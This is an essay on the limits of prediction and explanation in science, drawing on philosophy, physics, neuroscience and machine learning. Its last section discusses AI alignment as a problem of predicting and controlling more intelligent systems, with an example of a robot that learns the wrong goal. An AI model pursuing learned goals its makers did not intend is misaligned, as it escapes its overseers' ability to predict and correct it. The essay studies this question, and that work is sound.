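John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* treats what prediction misses as part of the system itself, rather than as someone's grasp of it. He imagines a box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Competition organisers collect hundreds of thousands of measurements of how far the wheel turns when someone turns the crank. The winning entry combines several machine-learning methods and predicts the wheel's movement almost perfectly. It is a *black-box model*, meaning that it maps inputs to outputs without describing what lies between them.

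A closed box that connects a crank to a wheel might contain three gears in a row or five. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so with any odd number the wheel turns the same way as the crank. The sizes of the middle gears don't affect how far the wheel turns. If the first gear has 20 teeth, the second 35 and the third 40, the wheel turns 20/35 × 35/40 = 20/40 of a turn for each turn of the crank, because the 35 cancels out. Nobody could work out from rotation data alone, however much they had, whether the box holds three gears or five, but they could find out by opening it.

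Wentworth therefore proposes that a model is about a system's "gears" if it could predict everything the system visibly does and still be proved false when someone opens the system up. The winning entry fails this test because it implies nothing about the inside. He thinks this matters even to people who care only about the wheel. If somebody uses a motor to spin the crank faster than any hand could, the new inputs lie outside the data. If the lid has a switch that disconnects the gears and has never been used, the black-box model will be wrong as soon as somebody uses it. A person who has seen the gears can account for both the motor, which is an environmental change, and the switch, which is a design change.

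People can sometimes work out part of a mechanism without looking inside the system, if they combine the data with other knowledge. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and found that they were slightly unfair. A century later the physicist Edwin Jaynes reasoned that the hollowed-out pips would make some faces lighter than others, and that the last cut in making the cube would be the hardest to get even, leaving one axis slightly long or short. Wentworth reports that these two faults accounted for all the bias in Wolf's figures. Unlike a table of how often each face came up, Jaynes's model implies that one of the dice was shorter between the 3 and the 4 than along its other axes, which anyone who found the die could check with callipers.

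Wentworth's test checks whether a model makes claims about a system's insides, but such claims can be false, as many were in the old theory that heat is a fluid. The gearbox example also separates understanding from answers to what-if questions less cleanly than it first appears to. Suppose every gear wears slightly, leaving a little slack wherever two gears meet. A row of five gears has four such contacts and a row of three has two, so the wheel in the five-gear box will have about twice as much play. The two boxes behave alike only while they are new and somebody merely turns the crank. "What would I find if I took off the lid?" is also a what-if question, and a black-box model cannot answer it.

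### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues built something close to Wentworth's competition entry to test whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler had, would also arrive at something like Newton's mechanics. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data.

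In Newton's mechanics, what a planet does next depends on its *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which they labelled stretches of orbit with a number calculated from the state by a simple formula, then trained a copy of the network a little further on each. With so few examples, a copy's answers for other orbits depend on how it tends to generalize. If the original training had led the network to sort orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

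The second test concerned the force of gravity, which is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so that distance made no difference at all. When they gave the true states to a simpler method of prediction, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

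Nobody could work out the force on a planet from its path alone, because a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit around a sun. To make the test fair, the researchers included two true values of the force from every test system in the training data. One value would have been enough for anyone who knew Newton's law, under which the force at twice the distance is a quarter as strong. When the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, the search again produced a wrong law.

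The network had therefore learned to predict orbits without learning anything that helped it with forces, though it is less clear why. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary code, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly recovered the order of the intervals, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

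They trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding random noise to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions each network could use. They then looked for quantities that they could calculate from a network's internal activity with a simple linear formula. For a network that used the last 100 positions, they could calculate the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the formula captures) of about 0.998, but the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9. For a network that used only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

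The network with the longer memory, which worked more like Kepler than like Newton, made the more accurate predictions. Fitting an ellipse to 100 noisy points averages out much of the noise, which a calculation from two points cannot do. Someone choosing between the networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have rejected the one whose workings looked more like physics. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of the world.

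Neither experiment shows that the more Newtonian network would do better if conditions changed. Liu and colleagues only speculate that it would, and in one respect their data rule it out. Every orbit in the data circled a sun of the same mass, so neither network could have learned how the sun's mass affects a planet's motion. Newton's law implies, for example, that if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape. A better test would be to knock a planet off course halfway round. The network with the short memory should recover after two new positions, while the other would keep fitting an ellipse based partly on the old orbit. The experiments show that networks with very different inner workings can make good forecasts, but how much those workings matter under other conditions will remain unclear until someone reports such a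 result.

### A trade-off in neuroscience

In astronomy, the theory that people could understand eventually gave excellent predictions too. Chirimuuta argues that some parts of neuroscience cannot have both understandable theories and excellent predictions. Her examples are models of the signals brain cells send under different conditions. Engineers use such models with electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, to let paralysed people move a robotic arm or a cursor.

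For almost three decades, engineers could decode intended movements from neurons' firing rates with a very simple model. It assumes that each neuron fires fastest for movement in one direction, called its preferred direction, and more slowly the further the intended movement departs from it. The engineer draws an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, makes its length proportional to the firing rate and adds up the arrows. If a "down" neuron fires twice as fast as a "left" neuron and the others are quiet, the intended movement is downwards and about 27 degrees to the left. The model worked surprisingly well even though it also assumes, falsely, that preferred directions are evenly spread. Newer decoders use neural networks, which get the cursor to its target faster and cope better with changes in the neurons from one day to the next. But the engineers who build them cannot say, even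 roughly, how the trained network relates firing rates to movement.

Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in vision. Early models assumed that a cell in the retina or visual cortex adds up the light in some parts of its field of view and subtracts the light in others. These models predicted cells' responses to dots and bars in the laboratory but failed on photographs and films. Neural networks predict responses to photographs and films as well. In one study, a network trained only on cells' responses to random flicker, like the snow on an untuned television, also made fairly good predictions for films of natural scenes. So a network that nobody understood predicted responses in a changed environment better than the well-understood early models did.

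Chirimuuta gives four reasons why the older models were easier to understand. Scientists could draw them as circuits, the models stated explicit assumptions about what neurons do, their outputs rose in proportion to their inputs, and scientists could read their equations. She doesn't think better tools for inspecting networks will remove the difference. Even if somebody wrote out the equation inside a trained network, it would have so many terms that a neuroscientist could not see at a glance what changing one of them would do. The network is this complex because it predicts well by closely following the brain's own complicated responses. She expects the same trade-off wherever scientists want to predict a complicated system outside the laboratory.

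The networks Chirimuuta discusses are a difficult case for Woodward's account of explanation because they can be used to predict how a cell would have responded to a different picture. Chirimuuta says scientists cannot learn from them why the cell responds this way rather than another, for example because doing so would represent natural scenes efficiently. She leaves open whether Woodward should count the networks as explanations. Some neuroscientists have proposed to settle such questions by redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control the brain, which she rejects as a change of subject.

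Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she confuses understanding a model with understanding the brain. A complicated model is hard to understand, but it may still help neuroscientists understand the brain, which is their aim. Crook and Kästner imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, which he can do perfectly in his head. Alice's model includes all five with different weights. She makes arithmetic mistakes and always leaves out the fifth factor, but her predictions are still much better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the system better than Bob does, although he understands his model better than she understands hers.

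The distinction is sound, but Crook and Kästner assume part of what their example needs to prove. They measure Alice's understanding by her predictions, but the dispute is about whether better predictions mean better understanding. Alice also has only a few terms to keep track of, so she can see that raising the second factor raises the total. Chirimuuta says nobody can do this with a large network.

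One of their real examples makes a better case. Researchers wanted to know whether temporary changes in the strength of connections between neurons help animals hold things in working memory. They trained some neural networks with this feature and some without. Both kinds could remember items despite distractions, but those with the feature coped better when the researchers removed connections, and their activity looked more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned this by changing the networks' design and seeing what happened, without having to read the networks' equations. The results gave them a reason to look for the same feature in the brain.

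A result about networks is useful to a neuroscientist only if it carries over to brains. Emily Sullivan's 2022 paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, focuses on this issue. It argues that understanding is usually limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting what a model does to what it is supposed to be about, rather than by the model's complexity. A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs can help doctors understand the disease because they already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is malignant. A network said to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces may be no more opaque, but little independent evidence links faces to orientation, and the network may be picking up on grooming or the choice of photograph.

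On Sullivan's view, then, examining the network's inner workings is often the wrong remedy. Further evidence about moles would help doctors more than a complete account of the network's calculations. Her argument is strongest when scientists already know roughly what connects the inputs to the outputs. In Chirimuuta's cases, scientists are using the model to find that connection, and they can hardly check the link between the network's function and the brain's until someone can say what the network's function is.

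Freeborn asks instead whether the network itself understands anything. He proposes a deliberately undemanding standard that humans and machines could both meet. A system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the target, if stable principles connect the model to the target, and if the model supports reliable predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees. He thinks deep-learning systems often have this kind of understanding, but in a "fractured" form. Their internal variables do not correspond to the natural variables of the subject, and their competence is a collection of locally reliable pieces with little to unify them.

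The orbit experiment fits this description well. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted the paths of planets that were not in its training data. By Freeborn's standard, it probably had some understanding of where planets go but none of the forces on them. This answer is more informative than a yes or no, but it depends heavily on the standard. Freeborn says that meeting his criteria may not be enough for the kind of understanding that scientists have of causes and mechanisms, and Strevens or Khalifa could accept everything he says about networks but deny that they understand in the sense that matters to science.

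### Explanations that forecast nothing

The other half of the case against Hempel is that people can explain some events they could not have predicted. Michael Scriven's standard example, in a 1959 article in *Science*, was evolution. Suppose two species of rodent live on a low island and only one of them can swim. A flood covers the island, and only the swimmers survive. A biologist can explain why they survived, but she could not have predicted it without predicting the flood. Over longer periods, she would also have had to predict which mutations would occur. Scriven concluded that an explanation can be perfectly satisfactory even if nobody could have used it to predict the event.

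Hempel answered that he had never claimed anyone could foresee the flood, only that someone who knew about it in time could have deduced what would happen. Scriven replied with cases in which people learn about the cause from its effect. When a bridge collapses and engineers blame metal fatigue, they may know that the fatigue was bad enough to bring it down only because it did come down, so no one could have known this beforehand.

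His other example was paresis, a form of paralysis and dementia that can appear many years after a syphilis infection. Only syphilis causes it, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. If a patient develops paresis, a doctor can say that he has it because he had syphilis. But if she had found the syphilis twenty years earlier, she should have predicted that he would not develop paresis. Suppose, for illustration, that one untreated patient in twenty does. A doctor who predicts "no paresis" for all of them will be right 95 per cent of the time, and the patients she is wrong about will be the ones whose illness she can later explain.

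Hempel denied that syphilis explains paresis at all. He pointed out that a man who wins a lottery must have bought a ticket, but buying a ticket does not explain why he won. In his view, syphilis is only a necessary condition for paresis, and doctors will not be able to explain the disease until they discover what distinguishes the syphilis patients who develop it from the rest.

The what-if view can accommodate both sides here. If this patient had never caught syphilis, or if a doctor had cured it early, he would not have developed paresis. This definite claim about an intervention is true even though the doctor could not have forecast his illness. Similarly, the biologist can say that the other rodents would have survived if the flood had not come, or would have had a better chance if they had been able to swim. Scriven himself accepted that evolutionary theory supports such conditional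 claims. These explanations make no forecast because they do not specify which conditions will occur.

This reply counts too many things as explanations. The man would not have won the lottery without a ticket, so by the same reasoning his ticket explains his win, and having a brain explains why the patient developed paresis. Woodward's view needs a further restriction, and the usual one is to ask what the explanation is meant to contrast with. Syphilis explains why this man has paresis when his uninfected brother does not, which is the question Scriven was asking. Hempel was asking why the man has paresis when another syphilitic patient does not, and syphilis does not explain that, since changing the infection would make the same difference to both patients.

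The conditional claims about the rodents are also hard to check, because nobody can rerun the flood. Biologists have to rely on what they know about drowning and on comparable cases elsewhere. The evidence about paresis is much better. A doctor who knows that only syphilis causes paresis can't tell which syphilis patients will develop it, but she can predict that it will become rare if doctors start to cure syphilis early. This is a qualitative prediction about a whole population under an intervention. It came true after penicillin came into use in the 1940s, even though nobody had discovered why some untreated patients developed paresis and most did not.

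## The claim that complex systems cannot be predicted

Doctors in 1930 could not predict which syphilis patients would develop paresis, but they might have been able to if someone had discovered what made those patients different. Several philosophers and scientists have claimed that some predictions about complex systems would remain impossible however much anyone discovered. Their reasons differ a good deal, and so do the predictions they rule out. People who repeat their conclusions often leave out the restrictions the original claims included.

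### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Karl Popper directed his argument at what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development that let scholars forecast its next stage. Marxism was his main example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen") and thought that natural scientists mostly make conditional ones. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because they also know that the necessary conditions will recur, since the solar system's motions repeat and empty space isolates it from outside disturbance. Societies are neither isolated nor repetitive, so Popper saw no reason to expect that success in predicting eclipses would one day extend to revolutions.

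He also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A trend, such as the record-keeper's 20-degree gap, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, in which he claimed to have refuted historicism on strictly logical grounds with a five-step argument.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
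2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for historical prediction.
5. So historicists have set themselves an impossible task.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. If somebody in 1957 had worked out what the internet would be and how it would work, the idea of the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper found this convincing but did not consider it a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he later published what he considered a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. An outsider might still be able to predict a society's discoveries, but a society has no forecasters outside itself.

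Popper said his argument refutes predictions of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. An economist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. A demographer can estimate how many 40-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because most of them already live there as 20-year-olds.

The second step is also more convincing about the content of discoveries than about their pace. In 1975 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double about every two years. He did not know how engineers would manage it, but the prediction held roughly true for decades. Popper would rightly have called this a trend and warned that it could stop, but Moore still made a useful coarse prediction about the growth of knowledge.

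The move from the third step to the fourth is weaker. According to the encyclopedia, Richard Hudelson objects that Popper has not shown that there are no laws of social development or that nobody could know them. If such laws were conditional, they could be true and well supported even if nobody could use them to predict the next century.

### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adopted Popper's argument and added three more. He wanted to challenge the authority of managers and civil servants, who justify their power by claiming to know what their policies will do. He thought their record was poor, citing, for example, a study in which sophisticated economic forecasts for the richer countries did worse than assuming that growth would continue at its average rate over the previous ten years.

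MacIntyre's first source of unpredictability is *radical conceptual innovation*. In an example he borrows from Popper, a man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When his friend asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, spokes and hub, and realises that he has just invented it. Jules Verne did predict flying machines, but MacIntyre says that anyone who already had the ideas of a bird and a machine only had to combine them. The argument therefore covers only inventions that need a radically new concept.

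MacIntyre also appeals to Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a rich enough system, whether it has a proof. He concludes that no computer program could predict even some of the currently unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This does not follow, because Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for *every* formula. A program could search through all the short proofs and list the formulas they establish. It would then have proved those formulas itself, much as the man in the Stone Age invented the wheel, so Popper's simpler point holds without the theorem.

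The second source is *decisions that people have not yet made*. Someone who is still making up her mind cannot predict what she will choose. A well-informed observer might be able to, but he also has decisions left to make, and some of them will affect her. MacIntyre infers that nobody can predict another person completely. The inference is sound for people who deal with each other, but it does not apply to an observer whose decisions don't affect the person he observes, or to one who accepts predictions that are usually right.

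MacIntyre's third source of unpredictability is that social life resembles a game. Each player tries to predict the others, who are trying to predict him, and all of them gain by hiding what they know and misleading the rest. It may also be unclear which game they are playing. MacIntyre imagines a union, an employer and a government negotiating a contract. Some of the union's leaders will soon retire and hope for jobs with the employer or the government, while a government negotiator plans to stand for election in a district where the union vote matters. A model with three players who each have one interest would leave out these personal interests.

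MacIntyre gives an example from 1968, when two researchers simulated the Vietnam War. They relied on official American figures that the military had falsified, and the Tet offensive proved their predictions wrong. The researchers proposed to include the causes of the offensive in later models. MacIntyre objected that nobody can list all the relevant factors in such a situation until it is over.

Game theorists have a partial reply to the problem of players who try to outguess each other. A footballer who always shoots penalties to the left becomes easy to stop, so good players mix their shots unpredictably, but in proportions that the theory can predict. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 professional penalties and found that kickers scored about equally often whichever side they chose. The theory implies this because a kicker who did better on one side would use it more until goalkeepers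 adjusted. Nobody could have predicted the next kick from these findings. The reply also works only when everyone knows what the game is, which is seldom true in wars and negotiations.

The last source of unpredictability is *pure chance*. William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill, an accident no political theory could have predicted.

Human beings can be unpredictable in these ways and still obey the laws of physics. MacIntyre imagines mobile computers that compete, cooperate and make decisions. Every movement they made could be explained electronically, but they would be no better than people at predicting radical inventions, choices they had not yet made, one another's strategies or a power cut.

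MacIntyre also lists things that people can predict. People keep to timetables. In an informal experiment, the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if nothing had been arranged. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People catch more colds in winter, and in Britain and Germany a child's social class has long been a good predictor of their education. MacIntyre points out that people can rely on such regularities without knowing what causes them, and that historians can often explain an event that nobody could have predicted. On this he agrees with Toulmin and Scriven.

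In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that the subjects of social science lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically are bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that this view would make social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the paper but thought it had the order of explanation wrong. He held that many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves help to make those events what they are. Whether a crowd is taking part in a riot or a revolution, for instance, depends partly on what the crowd thinks it is doing.

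By 1981 MacIntyre no longer treated the failure to find laws as a failure of social science. He thought its best generalisations hold "characteristically and for the most part", with exceptions that nobody can specify beforehand. This is a difficulty for anyone who follows Woodward, because researchers who cannot say when a generalisation applies cannot say which what-if questions they can answer with it. They could still find out case by case, by testing whether it holds under particular interventions.

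### Errors that double

The argument from chaos has nothing to do with minds or knowledge. It applies to systems whose equations scientists may know perfectly. If a forecaster's measurement of the present state is out by a small amount δ₀, then after a time t the error has typically grown to about

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt),

where λ, the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast nearby states separate. The inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time. If Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast lasts for

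t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which makes the Lyapunov time about 2.9 days. A forecaster measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees and considers a forecast useless once it is off by 10 degrees. The error must grow a hundredfold to reach that limit, which takes between six and seven doublings, or about 13 days. Each thousandfold improvement in her instruments would allow about ten more doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so extend the useful forecast by about 20 days.

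Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered that small initial differences can grow rapidly in a simple model of the atmosphere, argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before, and there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, which meteorologists have usually put at about two weeks.

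The formula also helps in judging the machine-learning forecasts that Sanjuán describes. The program that predicted a chaotic system for eight Lyapunov times did so while errors grew by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. The same group reached twelve Lyapunov times, a factor of about 160,000, by combining machine learning with a model based on the equations. Both forecasts were still subject to this error growth, but their errors started out very small because the system was simulated and researchers could supply excellent data.

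Chaos matters only over times much longer than the Lyapunov time. The solar system is chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is about five million years, so we can still predict eclipses. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that the slow churning of rock in the earth's mantle may be similar, with a Lyapunov time of at least 100,000 years. In pinball, by contrast, no player, however intelligent, can predict the ball's path more than a few bounces ahead.

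A system's averages can remain predictable long after its state has become unpredictable. One simple chaotic system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so sequences that start from 0.3 and 0.300001 will be unrelated after about 20 steps. But in the long run both will average close to 0.5 and fall below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time, as will sequences from almost every other starting point. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

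Such averages hold only for a particular system. If the 4 in the formula is changed to 3.83, the numbers soon settle into a repeating cycle of roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, with an average of about 0.54. This design change makes the system perfectly predictable. Someone with only a log of the old numbers would not have expected the cycle, but anyone with the formula could find it by trying the new value.

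For complicated systems, scientists usually have to estimate averages by simulation, so they need some reason to trust a simulated history that soon departs from the real one. In systems with a property called *shadowing*, a true history with a slightly different starting point stays close to the simulated one for a long time, so the simulation at least shows something the system could do. Sanjuán warns that shadowing can fail in systems that are unstable in more directions in some states than in others, and he thinks that models of the weather and climate may be among them. AI Impacts adds that the averages may shift unpredictably. A system may also have several long-run patterns, so that its averages depend on which one it falls into. Climate scientists therefore can't rely on theorems about chaos to confirm their averages and have to check them against records of past climates.

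### Processes without a shortcut

Some systems are hard to predict even with perfect measurements. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has studied many examples among *cellular automata*. The simplest consist of a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns of colour, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

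Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Finding its colour after 1,024 steps by following the rule means working out about 525,000 cells, since the cell depends on two cells one step earlier, three cells two steps earlier and so on. But when the number of steps is a power of two, as 1,024 is, one comparison is enough, because the cell will be black if exactly one of the two cells that many places to its left and right was black at the start.

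Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if carrying out its steps is about the fastest way to find out what it will do. He thinks such processes are common. His best-known candidate is rule 110, under which a white cell copies its right-hand neighbour and a black cell turns white only if both neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, rule 110 can perform any computation that a computer can. A general shortcut for rule 110 would therefore speed up every computer program, including those already heavily optimized. Most computer scientists think there is no such shortcut, although nobody has proved it in full generality.

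Questions with no time limit are even harder to answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Rule 110 can imitate any program, so no procedure can answer every question about whether some pattern will eventually appear in rule 110.

Irreducibility rules out predictions that take less computation than a full simulation. A computer that runs faster than the system can still simulate it and get the answer first. Irreducibility also concerns the system's exact state, and there may still be a shortcut for predicting a less detailed description of it.

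Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) looked for such descriptions in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single colour, which discarded some detail. They then searched for a new rule that worked directly on the blocks and gave exactly the same result as running the original rule for several steps and then grouping the cells. Using blocks of up to four cells, they found such a rule for 240 of the 256 original rules, including rule 110. They did not know whether larger blocks would have worked for the other 16.

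One of their examples, Rule 146, produces disorderly patterns but is simple enough to check by hand. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Under this rule, three cells in a row can all be black only if they and the cell on each side of them were all black one step earlier. Three steps earlier, the nine cells centred on them must all have been black. Suppose the row is divided into blocks of three, and a block is called "full" when all its cells are black. A block will then be full three steps later if and only if it and both neighbouring blocks are full now. This lets anyone predict the full blocks as far ahead as they like without following the individual cells.

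The prediction is exact, but it soon becomes uninformative. If the starting colours are random, one block in eight is full at first, one in 512 after three steps and one in about 33,000 after six. From then on, the forecast is nearly always "not full". Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but they could not guarantee that these are the features people care about, such as rain in a coarse description of the weather.

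### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of a bank's collapse may cause the collapse, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that correct public predictions of social events are not necessarily impossible just because people respond to them. Some economists once thought they might be, since people would respond to any forecast in a way that made it wrong.

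Suppose an economist wants to forecast the price of wheat. If she publishes a high price, farmers will plant more and the price will fall. Let her forecast be f dollars a tonne, somewhere between 0 and 300, and suppose that the actual price will be

R(f) = 240 − 0.6f.

If the forecaster says nothing, farmers will expect last year's price of 200 dollars and plant accordingly, and the price will be 120. She correctly predicts this in private, but if she publishes 120, farmers will plant less and the price will be 168. If she corrects her forecast to 168, the price will be about 139. She needs a forecast that is still correct after farmers respond to it. If R(f) is the price that results from publishing a forecast f, this means solving R(f) = f, which gives 150 dollars.

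Grunberg and Modigliani showed that some forecast of a price will be correct, even though the price responds to the forecast, if two conditions hold. The price must stay within some fixed range whatever the forecast, and it must respond *continuously*, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the price. If the forecast is at the bottom of the range, the actual price cannot be below it, and if the forecast is at the top, the actual price cannot be above it. So as the forecast rises from bottom to top, the actual price minus the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less. Because this difference changes without jumps, it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

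Announcing a prediction can make it false. Suppose a radio station can say only that a bridge will be jammed or that it will be clear. If it says "jammed", drivers take the tunnel and the bridge is clear. If it says "clear", they all take the bridge and jam it, so neither announcement can be true. The station can make a correct prediction by announcing a number of cars instead, provided that drivers respond gradually to the number.

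Public forecasts about a bank can be self-fulfilling. A forecast that the bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money, which makes it fail, while a forecast that it is safe keeps it safe. Since either forecast would come true, being right is no evidence that the forecaster understood the bank.

The theorem also assumes that the economist knows R, which means knowing how farmers will respond to forecasts that nobody has yet published. Robert Lucas later made a related complaint about models that economists use to evaluate new policies. Grunberg and Modigliani removed a logical objection to public forecasts, but economists still have to answer what-if questions about people to find the right forecast.

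### Predicting systems that think for themselves

In artificial intelligence research, *alignment* means building systems whose values agree with people's. In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that alignment depends on a more basic task, which they call the prediction problem. Building a safe system requires knowing whether its behaviour will lead to outcomes in some target set, such as those in which humanity survives or the system does not lie to its operators. They suspect that nobody can know this about a system more intelligent than its makers.

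The obvious objection is that one can predict the outcome from a system's goals without predicting its actions, just as one can predict that a chess engine will win without predicting its moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that there are three views of what a system's goals are, and that none avoids the problem. If goals simply summarise what a system tends to do, then knowing the goals already requires predicting its behaviour. If the system picks up its goals in training, somebody has to find out what they are. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might turn out to have the goal of making floors red, and start painting them when given red paint. If engineers could write the goals in directly, they would know what the goals were, but they do not know how to do this for the systems most likely to become highly intelligent.

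In a shorter version, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn applies this to training systems on human ratings of their answers. The ratings may improve behaviour during training, but nobody can predict from them alone how the system will behave outside training.

Prediction may not have to come first. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that a reliable way of giving a system its goals would bring researchers close to solving the prediction problem. A thermostat makes a room's temperature easier to predict by controlling it, and researchers might likewise make progress on control and prediction at the same time.

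The first argument that prediction may be impossible relies on Turing's result about whether programs stop. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no procedure can decide, for every possible AI system, whether it is safe. A system could run an arbitrary program and harm people if that program ever stopped. A procedure that could always tell whether such a system was safe could also tell whether any program would stop, which Turing proved impossible.

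Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the standard reply that the result rules out only a method that works for *all* systems. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will always behave like a calculator, but engineers still build reliable calculators. But they think the result shifts the burden of proof. A highly intelligent system could probably run any program, so its makers would have to show that it will never use this ability in an unpredictable way.

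That demand is reasonable, but Turing's theorem does not make it impossible to meet. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet programmers have proved important facts about particular laptop programs, including a compiler and the core of an operating system. However, they wrote those programs with proof in mind, and nobody writes a neural network that way.

Their own argument is about deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action.

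1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty how its deliberation will turn out, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out.
2. If there were a method for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system would be safe, the system could apply the method to itself. It would then know the outcome of some of its deliberations beforehand.
3. So there can be no such method.

The second step assumes that the method is simpler than the system, since otherwise the system might not be able to run it. An outsider with an enormous computer could perhaps predict what a person will have for dinner by simulating her brain. But the simulation would take far more work than her decision does, and she could not use it to save herself the work of deciding.

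Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss three ways around their argument. Engineers might build a system that cannot run the method on itself, the method might be more complicated than the system without being intelligent, or it might give only probabilities. They find the first two unpromising because nobody knows how to do either, but they concede that their argument does not rule out the third. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence. Someone can be nearly sure, without thinking about it, that she will not have ice cream for dinner. The argument is therefore against predicting with certainty, or what engineers call provable safety.

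They give two reasons for still worrying about probabilities. First, when the stakes include human extinction, "probably safe" is not good enough unless the margin of error is known, and there is no accepted way to calculate one. Second, they cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for an intelligent machine would then be as complicated as the machine and need control just as much. This stretches the theorem, which concerns regulators that are both as successful and as simple as possible. A thermostat keeps a room within a degree or two of 20°C, though nothing in it corresponds to the walls or the weather.

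The argument also applies only where the system's deliberation could affect the outcome. A chess program connected only to a screen can't move money out of a bank, and anyone can know this without predicting its moves. Restricting a system in this way is less helpful when people want to use it to run businesses or write software.

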